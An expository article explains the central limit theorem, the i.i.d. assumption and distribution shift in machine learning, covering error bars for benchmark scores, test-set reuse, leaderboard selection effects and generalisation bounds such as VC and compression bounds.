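# The Central Limit Theorem, the I.I.D. Assumption and Distribution Shift in Machine Learning

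## Why averages over many examples can be trusted

The central limit theorem is a result in probability theory about the average of many independent measurements of the same kind. Such an average approximately follows a bell-shaped curve around the true value, and the curve narrows as the number of measurements grows. People in machine learning rely on this theorem, mostly without mentioning it, whenever they test a model on a few thousand examples and report that it is right 95% of the time, since that figure is an average. The figure applies to later use only if the later examples come from the same source as the test examples. Statisticians call this condition, together with independence, the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, and a change of source is called distribution shift.

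### Distributions, samples and error rates

A distribution gives the probability of each example that a source can produce. The source might be a camera beside a forest track, and an example might be one image with its correct label, "animal" or "no animal". Nobody can write this distribution down, but people can collect a sample, which is a finite number of examples that the source happened to produce. P is the distribution that the training data come from, and Q is the distribution that the data come from when the model is in use.

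Developers fit a model to one part of their sample, the training set, and hold back another part, the test set, to see how well the fitted model does on examples not used in the fitting. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

The test is meant to estimate the model's error rate, which is the probability that it is wrong on an example drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution must be stated because the same model can have one error rate under P and a quite different one under Q. Nobody observes either rate directly, and a test gives only the measured error, which is the share of test examples the model got wrong.

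Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, a textbook for courses at the University of Copenhagen, gives the standard explanation of why a model's measured error can stand in for its error rate under P. Each test example is scored 1 if the model is wrong and 0 if it is right. Provided that nobody used the test examples to choose the model, each score behaves like the toss of a biased coin that lands on 1 with a probability equal to the model's error rate under P. The measured error is the average of those scores, so estimating an error rate is the same problem as estimating a coin's bias from repeated tosses.

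The argument needs the scores to be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independence means that the outcome of one draw gives no information about any other. Identical distribution means that every draw comes from the same distribution. Either can fail while the other holds. Ten frames of the same deer are not independent, even if each frame alone is a typical draw from P. If the first half of a set of unrelated images comes from one forest and the second half from another, the images are independent but not identically distributed.

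In machine learning, the second claim must also hold for examples that do not exist yet. Seldin describes supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) in three steps: the learner receives a training set drawn from a fixed, unknown distribution, returns a prediction rule, and then applies it to new examples from the same distribution. The third step makes an assumption about future data that we cannot confirm by examining the training set or the prediction rule.

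### What each theorem contributes

In their MIT course notes, *Central Limit Theorem and the Law of Large Numbers*, Orloff and Bloom (2022) state the two main results for n i.i.d. draws with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The standard deviation measures how far a single draw typically lies from the mean.

- **Law of large numbers.** For any tolerance a greater than zero, however small, the probability that the average of the n draws lies within a of μ approaches 1 as n grows.
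- **Central limit theorem (CLT).** For large n, the average approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n.

The law of large numbers gives the value that the average approaches as the number of draws grows, but not how many draws it takes to get close. That number can be larger than intuition suggests. Orloff and Bloom work out the case of a fair coin. After 100 tosses, the share of heads lies within 0.1 of one half with probability 0.96, but within 0.01 with probability only 0.24. The probability of being within 0.01 rises to 0.49 at 1,000 tosses and 0.96 at 10,000.

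We can also get that last number from the CLT, without counting cases. A single toss of a fair coin has a standard deviation of one half, so the average of 10,000 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005. A tolerance of 0.01 is therefore two standard deviations. By the CLT, the average is approximately normal, so it falls within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. The CLT thus describes both how quickly the average approaches the true mean and how the remaining error is distributed.

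The square root comes from a short calculation that uses both parts of the i.i.d. assumption. The draws are identically distributed, so each has the same variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). They are also independent, so their variances add, and the sum of n draws has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of that is σ/√n, called the standard error, which is the typical distance between a sample average and the true mean. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data, and gaining one more decimal place of precision takes a hundred times as much.

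For test scores of 0 and 1, σ equals √(p(1 − p)), where p is the error rate. This never exceeds one half, so the variance is finite, as the CLT requires. Unbounded losses might not meet this condition. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has such heavy tails that its variance is not finite, and the average of a million draws from it is no more stable than a single draw.

The average of many scores is approximately normal, even though each score is still either zero or one. The more asymmetric the distribution of individual scores, the more of them must be averaged before this happens. In Orloff and Bloom's plots, averages of 12 draws from a uniform distribution already match the normal curve closely, while a strongly asymmetric distribution needs many more draws. A model that rarely errs produces very asymmetric scores, so statisticians prefer exact confidence intervals when the sample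 is small.

With a large sample, the usual summary is the 95% interval, which is the measured error plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If many people each drew their own test set from P and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the error rate under P. Orloff and Bloom warn that this does not mean any particular interval has a 95% chance of containing that error rate. The 95% figure also applies only to the error rate under P, the distribution from which the test sets were drawn.

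### How much of the i.i.d. assumption the theorems need

The CLT can hold even when the data are not i.i.d., because the assumption is sufficient but not necessary. Lindeberg's version of the theorem, from the early 1920s, drops identical distribution. It requires independent draws with finite variances and, roughly, that no single draw account for more than a negligible share of the total variance. Other versions allow dependence. One covers sequences in which draws far apart in time are nearly independent, as with daily temperatures. Another allows past draws to affect the spread of the next draw, but not its expected value.

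Even when these extensions apply, dependence changes the standard error. Suppose that a test set of 10,000 images consists of 100 bursts of 100 nearly identical frames, and that the model gets each burst either entirely right or entirely wrong. The test set then holds only 100 independent scores. If the error rate is 5%, the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, but using n = 10,000 in the formula gives 0.22. The estimate is still unbiased, but the reported margin is ten times too narrow. If every image is a copy of the first, the measured error stays at 0% or 100% no matter how many copies are added. Seldin notes more generally that with dependent data the measured error may converge more slowly than the theorems guarantee, or not at all.

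Versions of the theorem with weaker conditions show that an average behaves well in more cases, but the average still describes only the sources that went into it. Suppose that half of a test set comes from a camera on which the model errs 2% of the time, and half from a camera on which it errs 8% of the time. The measured error will settle near 5%, with an approximate bell curve around it, as Lindeberg's version implies. That 5% describes an equal mixture of those two cameras and gives no information about the model's error on a third.

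### Three parts of the error in use

A single line of arithmetic separates the issues:

error rate under Q = measured error + (error rate under P − measured error) + (error rate under Q − error rate under P)

The equation is true by definition, since the added terms cancel. It is useful because more data affect its terms differently. The measured error is known. The first bracket is the sampling error. By the law of large numbers, it goes to zero as the number of test examples grows, and the CLT describes its size. The second bracket is the effect of the shift, which does not depend on the number of test examples from P.

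Suppose a classifier misclassifies 3% of daytime images and 25% of nighttime images. Its developers test it on 10,000 images, of which 9.1% are nighttime images, the same share as in P. The expected error is 0.909 × 3% + 0.091 × 25% = 5.0%. If the test finds that error rate, about 500 mistakes, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from 4.6% to 5.4%. The sample is large, the draws are independent, and the formula is the right one for this test.

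Then the customer installs the system where 30% of the images are taken at night. The error rate is now 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 25%, or 9.6%, nearly double the reported figure and far outside the interval. The classifier's error rates on day and night images are the same as before.

Collecting more data from P would not have corrected the failed prediction. With a million test images from P, the interval would be ten times narrower, from 4.96% to 5.04%, but it would still be centred on 5% when the error at the new site is 9.6%. Orloff and Bloom describe the same danger with badly calibrated instruments, whose readings average out to "a highly accurate estimate of the wrong thing". A smaller test would in a sense have misled less, because with 100 images and the same measured error, the interval would have run from about 0.7% to 9.3%, which nearly reaches the true value. The standard error falls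 to the size of the shift effect, 4.6 points, at about 22 images. Beyond that number the shift effect is larger than the standard error, and further images from P reduce only the standard error. By contrast, 100 labelled images from the new site would give an estimate centred on 9.6% with a standard error of 2.9 points.

The 4.6-point increase in the error rate is the product of two differences: the gap between the night and day error rates (22 points) and the change in the share of night images (20.9 points). If either were zero, the error rate would not change. A model that erred equally often by day and by night would keep its 5% error rate under any mixture of the two. A customer who used this model only by day would see an error rate of 3%, lower than the 5% measured in the test. So evidence that Q differs from P is not by itself evidence that the model will do worse, but it does mean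 that the test on P is no longer evidence that it won't.

Beery (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization*, a lecture at MIT, contrasts the standard setting, where the training and test distributions are equal, with real use, where she says they are not. Her examples include changes in weather, country and measuring instrument, medical images from a new hospital, and wildlife cameras in new places, each with its own mixture of species. Sometimes the model itself causes the change. Seldin gives the example of a system that predicts congestion on a network link. Once operators reroute traffic according to its predictions, the predictions no longer hold.

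Common practice makes such changes hard to see in advance. Developers usually shuffle their data before splitting it, which gives the training and test sets the same distribution, so the test cannot measure how a shift would affect the model. For data with a meaningful order, such as product reviews collected over several years, Seldin suggests training on the earlier reviews and validating on the later ones instead, so that the result reflects some of the change over time. This is a sensible precaution, though it covers only changes that have already happened.

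A test average can fail to predict future performance for three reasons. First, there may be too few examples. If five of the 10,000 test images show fog, the estimate for fog is an average of five scores, and theorems about large n give little reason to trust it. Second, the distribution may shift, as it did for the night images. The average then converges to the error rate under P, but the user experiences the error rate under Q. Third, the task may be new, so that the same input has a different correct output. A count of mistakes under the old rule then can't be used to estimate mistakes under the new one unless some further assumption connects the two.

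## Estimating a model's error from a test sample

Sampling error is the only term separating a model's measured error from its error rate in use that developers can bound from the test data alone. The simplest case is when the test examples are independent draws from P and nobody changed or selected the model after seeing its test score.

### A fixed model and a fresh test set

If p̂ is the measured error on n test examples, the 95% interval from the CLT is

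p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

Anyone planning a test can solve the formula for the sample size. A margin of ε requires n = 1.96² p(1 − p)/ε² examples, where p is the error rate under P. Nobody knows p before the test, but p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, so using that value always gives a large enough sample. For a margin of one percentage point, this is about 9,600 examples. A developer with good reason to expect an error rate near 5% needs only about 1,800.

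The CLT is an approximation at any finite n, and the theorem gives no way to tell how good the approximation is. Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, involves no approximation. For n independent scores that all lie between 0 and 1,

probability that |p̂ − p| ≥ ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²)

This bound holds at every sample size and for every error rate. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for n gives ln(40)/(2ε²). For a margin of one percentage point, that is about 18,400 examples, nearly twice as many as the CLT requires in the worst case. The table gives the 95% margins, in percentage points, for three test sizes.

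| Test examples | CLT, error rate 50% | CLT, error rate 5% | Hoeffding, any error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | 4.3 | 13.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Hoeffding's margin is wider because the inequality doesn't use the variance. The scores of a model that errs 5% of the time have less than a fifth of the variance they would have at a 50% error rate, which is the worst case. Its CLT interval is therefore much narrower than in the worst case, while its Hoeffding interval is the same width. For this reason, people tend to report CLT intervals for a single test and keep Hoeffding's inequality for proofs or cases where a guarantee matters more than a narrow margin.

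### Miller's case for error bars on language models

Language model developers have mostly reported benchmark scores without confidence intervals. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) argues that they should treat a benchmark as an experiment and print the CLT standard error beneath every score, along with the number of questions. He regards bootstrapping (resampling the observed scores many times to see how much their average varies) as unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, since the CLT formula already gives the standard error.

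He first assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. Benchmark authors seldom draw questions this way. They write some, collect others from exams and throw out the bad ones, so P is whatever distribution that process produces. The interval then measures how much the score would vary if the same people built the benchmark again in the same way. This is useful to know, but it is little help in predicting how the model will do on the questions customers ask.

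A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged. In his example, with question difficulty spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and further repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds. An analyst who treats the repeated answers as independent scores, as if each came from a new question, will get a standard error that is too small.

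When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends computing the difference in their scores on each question and then the standard error of those differences. Some questions are hard for both models, and subtracting removes that shared variation. In his invented example, one model leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark of 5,000 questions, and the other leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark of 164. The paired interval for the mathematics lead is 1.2 to 3.8 points, so that lead is probably real. The interval for the coding lead is −1.0 to 7.2 points, which is compatible with no difference. Under plausible assumptions, his sample-size formula for such comparisons gives about 970 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. He suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks.

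### Why small tests need other intervals

Many benchmarks are far smaller than that. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) accept the need for error bars but object to using Miller's formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They point out that expert-written questions are expensive and that newer benchmarks often have tens or hundreds of them. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million, and a well-known mathematics competition has 15 problems per exam.

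Checking how often an interval contains the true accuracy requires knowing that accuracy, so the researchers used simulated tests. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they generated 200 tests at each of four lengths (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 tests in all. They then built intervals by several methods and measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the 95% CLT interval had a coverage of only 92.5%, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

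The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over easy and hard tests, so coverage can be worse on some of them. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage at any single error rate. With 100 questions and an error rate of 50%, the CLT interval contains the true value about 94% of the time. With an error rate of 5%, this falls to about 88%, because the estimate rests on roughly five mistakes. The number of questions is therefore a poor guide to coverage on its own, and it helps to check how many times the rarer outcome occurred as well.

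The formula fails when a model gets every question right, because the estimated standard error is then √(0 × 1/n) = 0 and the interval has no width, however few questions the test had. The formula can also produce limits below 0% or above 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a 20-question tool-use benchmark.

They recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval starts from the same normal approximation but calculates the standard error differently. Where the CLT formula uses the measured error, Wilson's method tries every possible error rate p, calculates the standard error √(p(1 − p)/n) that this p would imply, and keeps p if the measured error lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Solving the resulting quadratic equation gives the two ends of the interval:

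[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The centre of the interval moves from the measured error towards one half, as if the tester had added about two right and two wrong answers to the results. This keeps the interval from shrinking to zero width.

The Beta-Bernoulli interval is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, which describes how plausible each error rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, under which all error rates are equally plausible. After s mistakes in n questions, the updated distribution of the error rate is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. Given the prior, the error rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval, a claim that an ordinary confidence interval does not support.

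For five mistakes in 100 questions, the CLT interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%. Wilson's runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, and the Beta-Bernoulli interval matches it to within 0.1 percentage points. After 20 right answers out of 20, the upper limit for the error rate is about 16% with either of these two methods. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method, never has coverage below 95%. Bowyer and colleagues advise against it because it is wider than necessary, though someone might reasonably accept the extra width if an interval that is too narrow would be harmful.

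Their main simulation somewhat favors the Bayesian method because it draws the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. They checked this in an appendix, using accuracies concentrated in the middle, near the top or near the bottom of the range, and accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. With a mismatched prior, the Bayesian intervals were too wide for small tests, but their coverage was generally no lower than that of the CLT intervals.

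The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Miller asks for a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the CLT for benchmarks with thousands. Since Wilson's interval takes one line of code and does no worse on large tests, there is little reason not to use it for any single proportion. Bowyer and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that a large benchmark made up of different sub-tasks cannot be i.i.d., and that its total number of questions therefore does not justify using the CLT. Lindeberg's version of the theorem covers such mixtures, so the overall average can still have a valid interval as long as the mixture of sub-tasks is fixed. Small samples matter when someone reports the score on one sub-task. They matter in a different way for measures such as the F1 score, because it combines two ratios instead of taking a simple average, and the CLT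 formula does not directly apply.

### Questions that come in groups

All the intervals so far assume independent scores. Many benchmarks break this assumption by design, for instance by asking several questions about one passage or translating one problem into ten languages. A model that misinterprets the passage is likely to get several of the questions about it wrong.

Suppose that the questions come in groups of m, and that any two scores in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's total is then mσ² from the individual scores plus m(m − 1)ρσ² from the pairs, which equals mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ). The groups are independent of each other, so their variances add, and the variance of the overall average is σ²/n multiplied by

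1 + (m − 1)ρ

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent, equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. With 1,000 questions in groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7 and the effective sample size is about 270. The correct margin is 1.9 times as wide as the usual formula gives. The bursts of identical camera frames are the extreme case, with a correlation of 1 and a design effect of 100.

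Adding more questions to the same groups soon helps very little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. With 100 groups and ρ = 0.3, that limit is 333. Going from 10 questions per group to 100 raises the effective sample size only from 270 to 326.

In practice nobody knows ρ, and groups differ in size. Miller uses clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the dependence from the data by adding up the products of deviations from the mean for every pair of scores in the same group. He applied it to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88,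 which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, it was 1.10. The correction varies so much that an evaluator has to calculate it for each benchmark and model.

The clustered formula also needs a large sample, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it fails when data are few. They simulated tests in which a model's accuracy varied between groups of questions. On small tests, neither the ordinary nor the clustered CLT interval reached its stated coverage. The clustered formula probably fails because it estimates the variation between groups from the groups themselves, and that estimate is poor when there are only a few groups, however many questions each one contains. Only a Bayesian interval that modelled the groups explicitly had the right coverage at all the sizes they tried.

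That result is stronger evidence against the CLT than for the Bayesian method. The simulated scores had an average within-group correlation of about 0.6, roughly double the MGSM figure, so the test was harsh. The Bayesian method also assumed the same pattern of variation between groups that had generated the data. The appendix changes the distribution of overall accuracies but keeps that pattern, and real passages may well vary differently.

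### Choosing among many models on one test set

Developers usually test many versions of a model and keep the one with the lowest measured error, which biases that model's measured error downwards. If 100 models all have an error rate of exactly 5% and make their mistakes independently, the standard error on a test of 10,000 examples is 0.22 percentage points, and the lowest measured error will typically be about 4.5%. That is outside the usual interval, though none of the models is better than the others. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a model chosen with knowledge of earlier test results is no longer independent of the test data, so the guarantee for a fixed model does not apply to it.

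If all k models existed before anyone ran the test, the correction is simple. The probability that at least one of the k estimates is off by ε or more is at most the sum of the k separate probabilities, which by Hoeffding's inequality is 2k exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.05 gives a margin that holds for all k models at once, including whichever one turns out best:

ε = √(ln(40k)/(2n))

With 10,000 test examples, the margin is 1.4 points for one model, 2.0 for a hundred and 3.0 for a million. The models need not be independent, and the margin grows so slowly that trying many fixed models on a large test set carries little risk.

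The correction for testing many fixed models can fail when people design new models after seeing the scores of earlier ones. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) distinguishes this adaptive case from the fixed one and identifies it as the concern. Suppose a test has 10,000 examples in two equally common classes, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. Each set scores slightly above or below 50% by luck. The person then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and submits the majority vote of all 1,000 sets. That vote will score about 60% on this test set but no better than chance on new examples. The difference is about 10 percentage points, while the correction for 1,001 fixed models would have allowed a margin of only 2.3.

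Overfitting to the test set turned out to be much milder in ordinary machine learning than in this example. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) studied 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. If contestants were overfitting to the public part, their public scores should be better than their private ones.

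The researchers found little sign of this, even in competitions with up to 35,000 submissions. In all but five of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points in either direction, and the differences were about as often negative as positive. The five exceptions had very small test sets or splits that were not i.i.d. One used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. The highest-scoring submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically of less than one percentage point. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test set that many people will reuse, and conclude that distribution shift may be a more pressing problem than reuse.

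*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) offers one explanation for why the overfitting was mild. It found that models built for ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, agree in their predictions surprisingly often, and it proved that such similarity limits overfitting. A hundred models that make nearly the same mistakes provide far fewer than a hundred independent chances of getting a high test score by luck. Incentives may also have helped, since a Kaggle contestant gains nothing from a high score on the public part of the test set unless the model also scores well on the private part.

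Despite the Kaggle result, selection can still be harmful in other cases. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches over hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training. About 40% of the runs showed some overtuning, the paper's term for overfitting the data used to compare settings.

Language-model leaderboards have a further problem: some developers could choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their prompt. The site uses the votes to score each model. They found that a few companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best one's score, and they counted 27 such versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. To measure the effect of luck alone, they submitted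 two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

A gap of 17 points is unremarkable when each score has a margin of error of about 20. With margins of that size, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also simulated versions that differ in quality, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Part of that gain would be legitimate, since the chosen version may really be better. The researchers disclose that many of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but the selection effect can be derived without relying on their results.

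They also trained models on varying amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of this data from zero to 70% raised the win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but had limited benefit on other tasks. This problem differs from lucky selection because the models really did improve on Arena-style prompts. A larger test of the same kind would have confirmed the improvement without showing that it was mostly confined to that distribution.

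Ranking models involves many comparisons at once, even when developers publish every score. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published scores of nine language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Nine models make 36 pairs, so he applied Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were then no longer statistically significant. This result is borderline, with a corrected p-value of 0.065 against a threshold of 0.05. Each of the three gaps exceeds two standard errors, so it would have been significant as a single planned comparison. Pairing the models' answers question by question would probably have separated more of the neighbours, but Chandrahas had only the overall scores.

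### Checks before believing an error bar

The order of these checks matters, because a failure early in the list makes the later arithmetic irrelevant.

1. Compare the source of the test examples with the place where the model will be used. None of the intervals above covers a difference between P and Q.
2. Find out how many models people scored on the same test set, and whether they designed any of them after seeing earlier scores. If they did, use a fresh test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, suggests keeping several in reserve and demoting each used one to a validation set, on which developers may go on comparing models.
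3. Count the independent groups (passages, patients, cameras) as well as the examples, and use a clustered standard error. With only a handful of groups, treat even that as too narrow.
4. Count the mistakes and the correct answers separately. If there are fewer than about ten of either, replace the CLT interval with Wilson's or the Beta-Bernoulli interval.
5. When the decision is between two models, look at the interval for their difference on the same questions, and correct it for the number of pairs compared.

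## Allowing for the fact that the model was fitted to its data

The intervals for a fixed model do not apply to its error on the training set, so using them requires a test set of labelled examples that could otherwise have gone into training. The CLT and Hoeffding's inequality describe a model that does not depend on the examples used to score it, while a training algorithm picks its model because that model does well on the training examples. For example, a program could store every training image with its label and answer "no animal" to any other image. Its training error would be 0% whether it stored ten images or ten million, whatever its error rate under P.

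Training can select a model that does well on its examples partly by luck, just as choosing the best of many models on one test set can, but training chooses from far more models. All the models that the algorithm could have returned form the hypothesis class, written H. The generalisation gap is the difference between the chosen model's error rate under P and its error on the training examples. In a larger class, it is more likely that some model fits the training examples well by luck, so the classical way to bound the gap is to measure the size of the class.

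### Counting the models

The simplest bound, for a finite class, extends the correction for testing k fixed models on one test set. That correction used the union bound, which adds up the models' failure probabilities and is valid even if the failures are dependent. By Hoeffding's inequality, each probability is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

With |H| models in the class and n training examples, the probability that at least one model's training error differs from its error rate by ε or more is therefore at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²).

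Now set this equal to δ, the probability of failure that we are willing to accept, and take logarithms. This gives 2nε² = ln|H| + ln(2/δ), so with probability at least 1 − δ every model in H has a gap of at most

ε = √((ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

The algorithm's choice is one of those models, so the bound covers it no matter how the algorithm searched. The correction for k fixed models may not hold if people design new models after seeing test scores, but here H already contains every model the algorithm could return on any data.

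The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so the class can be enormous. Suppose it contains 2^1000 models, so that 1,000 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Then ln|H| is about 693, and with a million examples and δ = 0.05 the bound is √(696.8 / 2,000,000), or about 1.9 percentage points.

A network with a billion 16-bit parameters takes 16 billion bits to specify. With the same million examples, the bound is about 7,400 percentage points. Error rates cannot exceed 100%, so this bound rules nothing out, and theorists call it vacuous. Reducing it to 1.9 points would take 16 trillion independent examples. As a rule of thumb, a guarantee of ten points needs about 35 examples per bit in the model. The large network may still do well, since the bound is only an upper limit. Even a tight bound would apply only to data drawn from P.

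### Infinite classes

If the parameters are real numbers, the class is infinite and the counting argument fails. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis solved this in 1971 by counting labellings instead of models. There are infinitely many straight lines in a plane, but they can divide a finite set of points in only finitely many ways. With two labels, three points have eight possible labellings, and lines can produce all eight if the points are not in a row. Four points have sixteen, and lines cannot produce all of them however the points are arranged.

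The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. For lines in a plane, it is 3. A class of VC dimension d can label n examples in at most (en/d)^d ways once n is at least d. This bound grows far more slowly than 2^n, the total number of possible labellings.

One obstacle remains, because a model's error rate depends on its answers to every possible input and not just to n of them. The proof gets around this by comparing the training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size. Both depend only on the labels of 2n examples, so the union bound can run over those labellings. In a common version for two labels, with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the class has a gap of at most

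√(8(d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ)) / n)

For lines in a plane, this comes to about 2.0 points with a million examples and 16 points with 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.4 points for a fresh test set of 10,000 examples, so reusing the training data makes the bound much looser even for a very simple class.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) also explains the converse, that a class has a guarantee of this kind, valid for every possible P, only if its VC dimension is finite. The paper gives an example to show that counting parameters can be misleading. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter α, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a suitable α can make the curve oscillate fast enough to fit any labelling of suitably placed points. For neural networks, the capacity does grow with the number of weights, so the VC bound is no more useful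 for a very large network than the counting bound.

### Networks that fit random labels

For a while it seemed possible that training reached only a small, well-behaved part of the class, in which case the classical bounds would explain why networks work. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training standard image networks on the true data and again on a copy with random labels.

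One of the networks Zhang and colleagues trained was a small version of Inception, with about 1.6 million parameters. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories. Without any regularisation (such as a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting), the network reached 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy on the true labels. With random labels, it again reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing. They had not changed the network or retuned the training settings, and fitting the random labels took only a small constant factor longer. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. Networks could even fit images made of random pixels.

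These results rule out an explanation based on class size alone. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must also hold for images with random labels, since these too come from a distribution. The gap there was about 90 points, so any such bound must allow a gap that large on the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that counting only the models that training can reach does not help, because training did reach the models that had memorised the random labels.

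Regularisation raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75% to about 89%, which is useful but too small an improvement to explain why the network worked. Suppose also that the data are noisy, so that even the best possible model has an error rate of 10% under P. A model that fits its training data perfectly then has a gap of at least 10 percentage points between its training error and its error under P, however large the training set. No bound on the gap that shrinks to zero with more data can apply to such a model, although its error rate may be close to the best possible.

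### Giving some models more weight than others

The counting bound allots every model in H the same share of the failure probability, δ/|H|. Nothing in the union bound requires equal shares. Before seeing the data, we can give each model h a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δπ(h). The total is still at most δ. Since only an error rate higher than the training error is a concern, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is enough, and it gives

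error rate under P ≤ training error + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The bound no longer depends on the size of the class. It depends instead on the weight assigned to the model that training returned. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) traces this bound to David McAllester's work in the late 1990s and notes that it reduces to the textbook bound for a finite class when all the weights are equal.

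One natural choice is to halve a model's weight for every extra bit in its description. The bound then depends on the size of the compressed model file. If a billion-parameter network compresses to 1,000 bits after training, the bound on its error with a million examples is again 1.9 percentage points above its training error. The compression method has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, since otherwise one could assign the trained model the shortest code.

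A compression bound differs between Zhang's two cases. Random labels have no pattern, so a model that reproduces 50,000 of them, each from ten categories, almost certainly needs a description of about 166,000 bits. The formula then gives a limit of 107%, which is vacuous, as it should be. A much shorter description may fit the true labels nearly as well.

PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) bounds develop the same idea. They apply to a probability distribution over models instead of a single model, and replace ln(1/π(h)) with a measure of how far that distribution departs from the original weights π. If thousands of neighbouring parameter settings work equally well, the bound does not have to include the bits needed to single out one of them.

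Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues on this basis that deep learning needs no new theory of generalisation. He reproduces the puzzling behaviour with a polynomial of degree 150 and a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The polynomial fits structured data with a simple curve, but can also fit pure noise exactly. In his view, good generalisation comes from combining a flexible class of models with a preference for simple ones that fit the data. He also cites evidence that larger networks often become more compressible after training, so adding parameters can tighten a compression bound even as it enlarges the class. He reports one result in which the bound guaranteed an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters. This bound is far from vacuous, but the 10,000 test images would still give a better estimate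 of the network's error rate.

Sterkenburg and colleagues are not persuaded that this explains why deep learning works. A compression bound is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that. Unlike the VC dimension of a class, the length of a model's description also depends on the choice of encoding, because a model that is short in one encoding can be long in another.

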